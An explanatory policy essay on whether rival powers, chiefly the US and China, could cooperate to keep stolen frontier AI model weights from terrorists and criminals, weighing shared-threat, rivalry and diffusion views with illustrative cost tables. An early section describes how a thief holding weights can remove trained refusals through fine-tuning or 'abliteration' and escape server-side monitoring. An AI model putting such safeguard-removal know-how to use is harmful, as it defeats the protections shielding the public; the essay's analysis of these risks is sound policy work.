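# Cooperation between rival powers to keep stolen frontier AI models from terrorists and criminals

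## What stolen model weights are and why rival governments might fear the same thieves

On 14 May 2026, while President Donald Trump was visiting Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that American and Chinese officials would discuss best practices for artificial intelligence (AI) "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist network, a criminal gang or a lone individual. The models are frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Mythos, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, had exposed serious holes in other companies' software, and officials that month feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to attack the financial system, Lawder wrote for Reuters. In September, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*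 (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

The two governments are also competing hard over this technology. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. Could the United States, China and other rival powers work together to keep stolen frontier models from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, and could fear of those groups outweigh the rivalry? The answer depends a good deal on what "get a hold of" means, since there are at least five ways to get a hold of a model and only one is stealing the model itself.

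### What a thief would be carrying

A large language model generates text by breaking its input into pieces, representing each piece as a list of numbers, and passing those lists through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition to predict what text comes next. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights. At first they are random and the output is gibberish. Training means running enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. When training ends, the weights contain whatever the model has learned about subjects such as chemistry or banking software.

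The result is a computer file of manageable size. Kimi K3, which a Chinese company released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the developer's own description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. That fits on one portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection would move it in about three and a half hours. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, also put frontier models in the terabyte range. It considered this size some help to defenders, because a transfer that large is easier to notice than a few pages of design notes.

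Model weights are worth stealing because they cost so much to develop. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates up to July 2026 in which the most expensive training run costs roughly ten times what GPT-4's did. These figures leave out most of the cost, because a company runs many experiments before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only some $500 million went into the final runs of released models. The weights also incorporate what the company learned from its successful experiments, so a thief gets those results without paying for them.

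Stealing a model's weights does not give a thief the skill to build the next model, although the weights do reveal some of the methods behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this know-how is scattered across code, documents and researchers' heads, whereas weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. A criminal gang may not care about the know-how because it wants a tool that works today, but a government hoping to overtake a rival wants both.

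According to RAND, anyone using a stolen copy also needs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, and enough computing power to run it. A skilled person might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes data-centre hardware rather than a laptop, but costs far less than training it. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model below half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

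### Why the safeguards do not survive the theft

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests. They also control access through their own servers, using measures such as software that screens questions and answers, logs of who asked what, and staff who can close an account. A thief who copies the model file avoids all of these server-side measures.

A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, so a thief who has the weights can remove them. One way is to train the model a little further on examples of compliant answers, which costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Another, called abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edit the weights so that the model no longer produces it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run a model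 with published weights on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however well those hold up in tests. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model, since the thief also holds a complete copy.

When a model is stolen, the loss of the company's ability to monitor users may matter more than the loss of the model's refusals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from using the best models partly because working on a company's servers exposed their methods, goals and targets to defenders. This is an inference about motives and is hard to verify, but a company cannot read the logs of a model running on someone else's hardware.

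Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the owner's permission. The owner keeps its copy, so a company may not notice the theft, and no one can take the stolen copy back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports on language models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### Four things that are not weight theft

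Bessent spoke of people getting hold of models, while Lawder, reporting the same plan, described the aim as keeping bad actors from exploiting them. Obtaining a model and exploiting it are different problems with different remedies, and many arguments about AI security go wrong by confusing them.

In the simplest case, someone misuses a model through the company's own service, by opening an account and asking for help with a fraud or a break-in. The company still holds the weights and sees the request, so it can refuse it or close the account. RAND set this aside as a separate problem from protecting weights. Screening requests doesn't stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights, which takes other defences, such as vetting staff, that in turn don't catch a customer whose request looks plausible.

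Outsiders can also gain access to a hosted model without the company's permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people from a private online forum got into Mythos on the same day Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test the model. The group kept using it regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes, and Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This was embarrassing for Anthropic, which had called Mythos too dangerous for general use. But Anthropic could shut off the group's access, and based on the reports, nobody took the weights.

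Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distiller sends the strong model a vast number of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and the maker of Kimi K3, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, CyberScoop reported. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's figure of more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models by MiniMax, another of the six. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights, but it differs from weight theft because the distiller never obtains the weights and ends up with a different model. It is also hard to class as the work of non-state actors, because although the accused are private companies, the agencies described the practice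 as a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

Some models don't need to be stolen because their developers have published the weights for anyone to download. Kimi K3 is one of these open-weight models, and most of the capable ones are Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict what people do with it and tighten the rules later. But Hall (2026) writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that people who download a model can alter it and strip out its safeguards. A downloaded model therefore gives its user the same control as a stolen one, though downloading is legal and the best closed models are still more capable than open ones.

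How much a theft would matter depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of models anyone can download. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with an AI model than with the other tools open to them. Any free model of nearly the same strength counts as one of those tools. In tests CAISI published in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took 57 percent of the available points on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how powerful an attack it can build. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that June, took 21 percent. So a thief with Mythos would have had a more capable model for building such attacks than any they could download that month. But such leads do not last. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the closed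 frontier on cyber tasks that summer, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

### The thieves and the powers

Non-state thieves would want different things from a stolen model. A terrorist network would want help killing people, while a criminal gang would want money, whether from using the model for fraud and extortion or from selling copies. A lone individual might want either, or might just post the file online for the thrill, giving everyone else access to it. RAND ranks attackers by their resources on a five-level scale and puts hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists together on the middle level.

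Insiders, meaning employees or contractors who already have some access, are hard to classify as state or non-state thieves. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider may act alone, sell to a gang, or work for a foreign government, in which case the theft is state espionage. Weights stolen by one country's spies can also leak again from a less careful owner, so state espionage can put them within reach of terrorists and criminals.

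Rival governments might fear the same thieves because a stolen model works as well against a bank in Shanghai as against one in New York. The powers that matter most are the United States and China, which Bessent called the "AI superpowers". American companies have more to lose to a thief because they keep their strongest models secret, while several leading Chinese developers give their weights away. But both countries have banks, hospitals and power grids that a criminal could attack. Russia is far behind both in AI, but it matters as the other party to the precedent people cite most often.

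That precedent is the problem of "loose nukes". When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across several countries, along with large stocks of enriched uranium and plutonium. The state that had guarded them was gone, wages went unpaid, and the records of the material were poor. American officials had worried about a Soviet attack for four decades, and now they also had to worry that somebody would steal or sell a weapon. The United States responded with the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle weapons that had until recently been aimed at it.

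People compare nuclear security cooperation with AI because in both cases two rivals fear third parties, the dangerous thing is a discrete object that can be locked up, and helping the other side guard its stock makes one's own citizens safer. But weights can be copied perfectly, so counting the stock after a theft turns up nothing missing. Some AI developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, whereas nobody in 1991 was giving plutonium away.

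### Three views

According to the shared-threat view, fear of non-state actors can lead rival powers to cooperate. Supporters argue that a stolen model would endanger both sides, and that rival governments have worked together against terrorists and smugglers before while competing over nearly everything else.

On the rivalry view, competition between the powers will keep such cooperation superficial or make it harmful, because each government has more to fear from the other than from any gang, and talks about securing models could leak secrets. Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the worry about leaks when he told Semafor that a US-China channel would probably involve intellectual property theft.

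The diffusion view is that dangerous abilities will spread legally, so guarding against theft matters little. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Hall, saying that once capable models are free to download, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

Different evidence would support each view. If the shared-threat view is right, there should be cases in which rivals jointly guarded something dangerous and continued after relations worsened. The cases to examine are American work with Russia on nuclear weapons after 1991, the later nuclear security summits, and hostile states' dealings with one another over hackers and terrorists. If the rivalry view is right, the US-China talks on AI up to December 2026 should have produced meetings and statements but little that required either side to give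 something up. The diffusion view depends on whether a criminal or terrorist group could steal and run a frontier model, and on how much more harm it could do with that model than with one it had downloaded for free.

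## The case that a shared threat can outweigh rivalry

Governments deter one another by threatening to retaliate. This works because a government has cities and power stations to lose and cannot easily hide. It works less well on a terrorist cell, which may own nothing worth bombing, or on a criminal gang that expects nobody to find it. People who hold the shared-threat view therefore argue that rival powers can keep deterring each other, but that the only dependable way to stop a terrorist from using a dangerous tool is to keep it out of reach. One power cannot do that if the other leaves its own tools unguarded.

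### Threats for rivals, locks against everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out this argument most fully. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. If one state came close to an AI that would let it dominate the rest, they expect the others to sabotage the project, using blackmailed insiders or hackers at first and missiles as a last resort. A state that foresees this will hold back, even though the rivals do not trust one another. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

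The threat of sabotage deters only those with a large AI project to lose. Rogue actors, by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, are also harder to predict than superpowers, and victims may struggle to trace an AI-assisted attack back to them. The researchers therefore propose deterrence to limit what superpowers intend to do and non-proliferation to limit what rogue actors are able to do. States have taken a similar approach to nuclear weapons by trying to keep the uranium and plutonium used in them from terrorists.

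They add that the fields they fear most favor attackers. A new germ can spread long before anyone has a vaccine, and the software in power grids and waterworks may go unpatched for years because operators cannot switch it off. Their example of what a determined group can do without AI is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Their evidence that AI would have made such a group deadlier is weaker. Some models without safeguards had outscored experts on virology tests, but answering questions about viruses is much easier than growing and releasing one.

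The first part of their three-part programme, compute security, would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks, so it could shut itself down in the wrong country. These controls would be a second line of defence if a model were stolen, because the thief would still need chips to run it. They would not catch a gang that rents chips from a law-abiding cloud company under a false name.

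Information security, the second part, protects the weights and the research behind them. Companies would give few people access to the weights and watch for disloyal insiders, intelligence agencies would tell companies how foreign hackers work, and states would agree not to publish the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skill. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep out well-funded terrorists, and insiders who want to release a model out of conviction, but not the best state spies. Keeping those spies out, they argue, could take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and would make sabotage by rivals more likely. They think publishing a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it. This lower security standard makes cooperation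 easier to imagine, since neither side has to shut out the other's spies, but it doesn't prevent a second leak from a copy the spies have stolen.

The third part, AI security, covers the safeguards on models that people use through a company's own service, such as trained refusals, filters and identity checks on customers. These safeguards do not work once the weights are stolen, so the programme relies only on guarding the weights and tracking the chips to deal with thieves.

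Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China has a reason to cooperate because "no one gains from letting these capabilities slip into uncertain hands", and they cite American cooperation with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms. They think that if the United States starts treating chips like fissile material, China may do the same. But their own example of chip smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. The controls that would keep chips from terrorists also keep them from Chinese companies, so Beijing has good reason to see them as restrictions on China.

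The political scientist James Fearon also concludes that small groups are the danger to worry about, but he doubts Hendrycks and colleagues' view that a rival with vastly better AI would threaten a state's survival. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that disarming a nuclear power would require finding and destroying its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. A country with well-protected nuclear weapons therefore remains too dangerous to invade, whatever AI its enemy has. He thinks AI will affect physical security more by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. States have reasons not to release a germ, since their own people might catch it, but more than one of the world's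 eight billion people would try.

If Fearon is right, coming second in AI would hurt the United States or China less than their governments fear, and less stands in the way of joint work against terrorists. Even so, he writes only that the two countries "could" have a common interest, and that acting on it would be extremely difficult because the AI abilities that could help terrorists also have such large civilian benefits.

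### The argument as Americans and Chinese make it

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In 2026 four of its participants, two from each side, debated the threat in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. In the opening essay, Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, argues that both governments are able to act because American and Chinese companies develop and run the vast majority of the best models. Both also have infrastructure and a public to protect. Chan describes "safety arbitrage", in which malicious people look for the least restrictive AI system in either country, so if one country has strict rules, they use the other's systems. He is writing about people who misuse AI services that anyone can buy, but thieves could look for the worst-guarded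 weights in the same way.

Chan's essay also gives a reason to cooperate that should appeal even to an official who worries only about the rival power. A non-state group could attack one country and make the attack seem to come from the other. The victim might then retaliate against a government that had done nothing.

Just before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Chan told his colleague Ryan Hass that such cooperation doesn't need "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests" (Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*). On that view, the two governments can cooperate even if each fears the other more than it fears terrorists, as long as they find measures that protect each of them from third parties more than they set it back in the competition. Patricia Kim asks even less of the two powers in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in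 the next 5 years?*, which calls for them to act "in parallel". Each could do that in its own labs without telling the other much.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants in the Brookings collection, argues that cooperation against non-state actors has an advantage over military or economic deals because it aims to restrict third parties' access to dangerous abilities and leaves each country's own AI development alone. A country that breaks an agreement to cap AI programmes gets ahead of its rival, whereas one that breaks an agreement to guard its model weights properly exposes itself to the thieves who threaten both countries. The rival therefore needs less proof that it is keeping its word.

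Qi Haotian, the other Chinese participant, thinks cooperation is feasible on three conditions. It should address specific dangers, such as AI-assisted break-ins at banks and hospitals, and leave political values alone. It should proceed in small, separate steps, such as each country adopting similar safety practices, so that officials learn how the other side behaves before they risk much. And it must not hold back economic development, which for Qi rules out broad limits on the spread of AI.

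The Chinese and American versions differ on this third condition. Zheng also warns against "comprehensive technology denial regimes". Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking every advanced chip, which comes close to such a regime, and their ban on publishing the most dangerous weights would fall heavily on Chinese developers, who publish most of the capable open models. For the official talks, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and open-source policy. That would make the talks easier to hold, but they would not cover chips or published weights.

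The general idea now has wide support. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, warned that terrorists with AI could threaten both countries. He had worked to preserve the American lead as President Biden's national security adviser, and he argued that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opening for early cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She reports that the chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Caixin Global's *As AI risks rise, China and US search for different guardrails* (2026) found that the two countries differ widely on how to regulate AI but have similar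 worries about proliferation and misuse by non-state actors. Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, told the state-run newspaper China Daily that cooperation is "responsible self-protection" (Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*).

Statements like these are easy to make, because no government wants terrorists to have AI. The writers also disagree about how much goodwill the work requires. Xiao, who thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, asks for more than Chan does. She wants a minimum of mutual confidence first and advises against new sanctions just before talks. Michael O'Hanlon, the second American in the Brookings collection, likes Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough unless the major powers act with shared purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. If preventing AI-assisted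 terrorism has to wait for a settlement over Taiwan, Zheng is wrong to think that the two governments can deal with the thieves separately from their rivalry.

### Why a rival's weak locks are one's own problem

Economists have a model for situations in which one party's safety depends on another's precautions, known as interdependent security. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) contrast two cases. An airline that fails to check a bag may pass a bomb to another airline, but the bomb can destroy only one plane. A virus that enters a network through one badly protected computer can damage all the others, because harming one machine does not use it up. A stolen AI model is like the virus. Thieves who took one from a Chinese lab could use it against both China and its rivals, and so could anyone they gave a copy to.

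An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that the yearly risk of non-state actors stealing a frontier model is 2 percent in country A and 6 percent in country B, that the two risks are independent, and that any theft costs each country 100 units. A second theft in the same year adds nothing, because the damage is already done. The chance that neither country suffers a theft is 0.98 × 0.94, or 92.12 percent, which leaves a 7.88 percent chance of at least one. (Nobody knows the real risks, so the figures only illustrate the logic.)

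| Situation | A's risk | B's risk | Chance of at least one theft | A's expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 6% | 7.88% | 7.88 units |
| A halves its own risk | 1% | 6% | 6.94% | 6.94 units |
| B comes down to A's level | 2% | 2% | 3.96% | 3.96 units |
| A halves its risk and some thieves turn to B | 1% | 7% | 7.93% | 7.93 units |

When A halves its own risk, it gains 0.94 units a year. When B cuts its risk to 2 percent, A gains 3.92 units, about four times as much, even though A's own labs are no safer. The gain is larger because B has more risk to remove. Each percentage point cut from B's risk is worth almost the same to A as a point cut from its own (0.98 units against 0.94). So the argument for helping a rival depends on the rival's labs being worse guarded, and on the first improvements there costing less than further improvements at home.

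The example also shows why B may not fix the problem by itself. Suppose the improvement would cost 5 units a year. B would gain only 3.92 from it, so B leaves its labs as they are, even though the two countries together would gain 7.84. If A pays 2 units and B pays 3, both come out ahead. Paying to guard a rival's dangerous goods, as the United States did in Russia after 1991, can therefore be in a country's own interest.

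The last row of the table covers the case where thieves choose their targets. Heal and Kunreuther point out that when one airline tightens its checks, terrorists turn to airlines with weaker ones. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started its journey on an airline in Malta, which they presume the bombers chose for its lax security. If A's better locks raise B's risk by one point, A gains nothing from its spending.

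In the extreme case, everyone's risk depends only on the worst-guarded lab. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule, under which the protection available to all equals the smallest contribution anyone makes. A sea wall works this way, because water comes in at the lowest stretch. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding, or leaving the work to others, would be smallest under this rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. That is encouraging for cooperation between two powers, although the participants were not rivals in an arms race. Frontier models also fit the rule only in part, because a thief who wants the best model has a reason to try the lab that holds it, even if that lab is better guarded.

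Kunreuther and Heal's earlier paper, *Interdependent Security*, has a more pessimistic result. Among identical parties, over a wide range of costs and risks, either everyone invests in protection or nobody does. Protection is worth less to a party that could still be harmed through someone else's poor security. With two countries and small risks, this discouragement is slight. Eliminating its own 2 percent risk is worth 2 units a year to A if B is perfectly secure, and 1.88 if B's risk stays at 6 percent. The effect grows with the number of poorly protected parties, and in a large network where no other machine is protected, the incentive to protect one's own falls towards zero. Two powers guarding a handful of labs are therefore in a better position than twenty countries would be.

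### What has to be true

The argument depends on the two governments fearing the same harm about equally. Zheng writes in the Brookings collection that their threat perceptions overlap heavily, but in the same essay lists differing threat perceptions among the reasons the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no results. In the invented example, suppose B thinks a theft would do it only 20 units of harm. The improvement is then worth 0.78 units to B and still 3.92 to A. The total of 4.7 is less than the improvement's cost of 5 units, so there is no longer a deal that would benefit both.

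The argument also assumes that a theft in one country harms the other, and how far this holds depends on the weapon. A contagious germ would cross the Pacific within days. A gang using a stolen model for fraud might rob only foreign banks, and its home government might not mind much. But the argument can hold even if only part of the harm spreads. In the example, B's improvement remains worth more to A than halving A's own risk as long as at least about a quarter of the harm from a theft in B reaches A. Even an attack confined to one country would do some harm to the other. A China Daily commentary argued in November 2025 that a major misuse anywhere would bring a global backlash, with restrictions that slow AI development in both countries.

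Finally, security help must do nothing except improve security. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how joint work might advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities for harm. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test that measures how well a model assists with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train a model to attack better. In the invented example, A gains 3.92 units a year from B's better security. If helping B reduces A's advantage over B by more than that, A is better off not helping.

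## The case that rivalry will win

A government that helps a rival guard its AI models can shut out its own spies. RAND ranks the best-resourced state operations as more capable attackers than terrorists or ordinary hackers, so the people most able to steal American and Chinese models probably work for the other country's government. On the view that rivalry will win, neither government really wants the other's labs to be secure.

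Both powers have good reason to steal each other's models. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a study of a possible US-China race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), Katzke and Futerman argue that stolen weights would let a country close a technological gap at minimal cost. They doubt that any country could keep such a project secret, since even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

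The comparison with loose nukes is weakened because governments have more reason to steal a rival's best AI model than its warheads. In 1991 the United States had thousands of warheads of its own, so few people in Washington wanted to steal a Russian one, and American intelligence lost very little when the Russian ones got better locks. A government that copies a rival's best AI model can use it and look for weaknesses in whatever the rival has built on it.

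### What better locks cost the spies

In the invented example of countries A and B, A saves 3.92 units a year when B tightens its security. If A's intelligence agency has a 50 percent chance each year of copying B's best model, and the tighter security cuts this to 30 percent, A loses on average a fifth of the copy's value each year. Helping B therefore benefits A only if A values the copy at less than 19.6 units, since a fifth of 19.6 is 3.92. A government that expects AI to determine who wins the next war would probably value it at far more.

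The best reply is to choose measures that stop criminals but not top spies. If these cut A's chance of copying the model only from 50 to 49 percent, A loses a hundredth of the copy's value. A then gains by helping unless the copy is worth more than 392 units, almost four times the 100 units of harm from a theft by non-state actors. The last column of the table shows the deal in which A also contributes 2 units to the work, which leaves it a net saving of 1.92.

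| A's yearly chance of copying B's model | Helping pays if the copy is worth less than | The same, if A also pays 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 19.6 units | 9.6 units |
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 39.2 units | 19.2 units |
| Falls from 50% to 45% | 78.4 units | 38.4 units |
| Falls from 50% to 49% | 392 units | 192 units |

Some security measures would probably hinder gangs more than spy agencies. Prompt software updates and limits on how much data can leave a server would probably stop many gangs, but an intelligence agency with its own stock of undisclosed software flaws might still get through. Measures against insiders are less selective, because a gang and a spy agency may try to bribe the same engineer, and stricter vetting works against both. Most real measures would probably fall in the middle rows, where the answer depends on how badly A wants the copy.

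The argument is also weaker than it looks because B benefits when an improvement keeps A's spies out. In the earlier example, B would not pay 5 units for an improvement that saved it only 3.92. But if the improvement also cuts A's chance of copying the model by 20 percentage points, B will pay the whole bill once it values keeping the model from A at more than 5.4 units, since a fifth of 5.4 covers the missing 1.08. If the improvement cuts A's chance by only one point, B has to value that secrecy at more than 108 units before it will pay alone. So B is most likely to buy without help the improvements that A would least like to fund, and A's money makes the most difference for improvements that barely hinder its spies.

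The United States and China don't quite fit the roles of A and B. Nearly all Chinese models have published weights, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so Chinese labs have less to protect, and American spies would lose little if those labs became more secure. The models most worth stealing are American, and their developers don't need Chinese money to guard them. Beijing would lose access if American companies improved their security, but it can't prevent that by staying away from talks.

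Washington worries instead that explaining its defences to Chinese officials would teach Chinese spies how to beat them. American officials could share general practices, such as how many people should have access to the weights, and keep the layout of any particular lab secret. That would limit what spies learn, but also how much the advice helps.

### Who gains more

A government might refuse a deal that it accepts would make it safer, because the deal helps its rival more. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued against colleagues who thought that states could cooperate if international institutions helped them catch cheats. He agreed that cheating matters, but argued that a partner may later attack, because no world government protects states from one another.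 A state therefore has to ask who gains more, as well as whether it gains at all.

Concern about relative advantage shapes much of the discussion of AI. According to an essay on China-US Focus, shared worries have rarely led to practical cooperation because people first ask whether each proposal would "advantage the other side". Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, favour cooperation, but they write that although both countries want to avoid the worst disasters, their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

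In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated how far this reasoning goes. Snidal had already shown, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two competitors or the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it.

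Whether guarding weights is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much it costs. Suppose A and B each start with a 6 percent risk of theft and can cut it to 2 percent. A country that does this saves itself between 3.76 and 3.92 units a year, depending on what the other does, and saves the other the same amount. If the work costs 3 units, each will do it whatever the other does. If it costs 5, each would rather leave it to the other, though each would be 2.68 units better off if both did it. Snidal's result suggests that relative gains should be a minor obstacle to cheap security measures and a larger one to expensive measures. But the United States and China are the two leading states in AI, well ahead of the rest, which is close to the case where he found the problem most serious.

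In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell answered Grieco by arguing that states' concern with relative gains comes from the constraints they face and is not innate. For AI, the constraint that matters most is probably what a lead lets a country do. If James Fearon is right that even vastly better AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear power, a rival's gain is unwelcome but survivable. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence has reason to worry much more about who gains. Grieco replied that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and that Powell had ignored other reasons why states care about relative gains.

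In an earlier paper, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that relative gains block a deal only if the states can neither credibly promise not to use their gains against each other later nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power. The first condition holds, since neither Washington nor Beijing could believe a promise never to exploit a lead in AI. The second does not hold for protection against terrorists. In the example, better security at B's labs saves each country 3.92 units, so if they split the cost of 5 equally, each ends up 1.42 units better off. However, they can't easily divide the side effects, such as secrets that one learns from the other during the work. Relative gains are therefore a stronger reason to keep joint projects away from those secrets than to refuse joint projects altogether.

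Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the race itself is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. Their reasoning concerns superintelligence, where the danger of war or of losing control would make even winning risky. It applies less well to the theft of model weights by a gang. A government could hold back its own AI programme and still want to copy its rival's model.

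### Pressure before talks

Senators were divided about cooperation, though not along party lines, when Semafor asked them about the planned US-China talks in May 2026. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said the two countries were competing more than cooperating and that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted to know the details first. James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue because he thought China would face the same kinds of threats as the United States.

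Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes the fullest sceptical argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He agrees with the shared-threat view that a biological weapon made by a non-state actor with AI could be catastrophic for both the United States and China, and that dealing with this risk will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks that fear of falling further behind the United States drives Beijing's AI policy more than fear of terrorists does. In terms of the example, B might value catching up with A at hundreds of units and avoiding a theft at 20.

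McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States, close enough to hope to catch up. He expects no effective agreement as long as China has that hope and does not fear punishment for breaking a promise. So he proposes limiting talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure", meaning much tighter controls on the chips and technology China can obtain. He estimates that this could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, Beijing would then see American AI as a grave danger and accept limits on both sides.

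His history is less convincing than his account of motives. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the two countries signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. Fearon explains the test ban partly by the fact that either side could easily detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere, so the treaty did not need the inspectors whom Moscow refused to admit. Reconnaissance satellites later let each side check limits on missiles too. That explanation suggests that any agreement to guard model weights would be harder to reach, because satellites cannot show whether a lab has secured them. However, a country that neglects its own labs is also at risk itself if the weights are stolen.

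McGuire's strategy also has a precedent in the 1950s. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in a 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American arms indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. In Fearon's reading, each side held out for better terms, and both spent heavily on the arms race in the meantime. If the two governments held out in the same way now, the worst-guarded labs would remain as they are while the standoff lasted.

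McGuire's argument also contains a tension. He writes that Chinese military strategists blame the Soviet Union's decline partly on its arms control concessions to the United States. Officials who believe that may be even less willing to concede from a position of weakness. Brundage and Werner expect that if the Chinese leadership saw American AI as a threat to its survival, it might cut corners on safety, which could make thefts more likely. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that chip controls have already failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement now.

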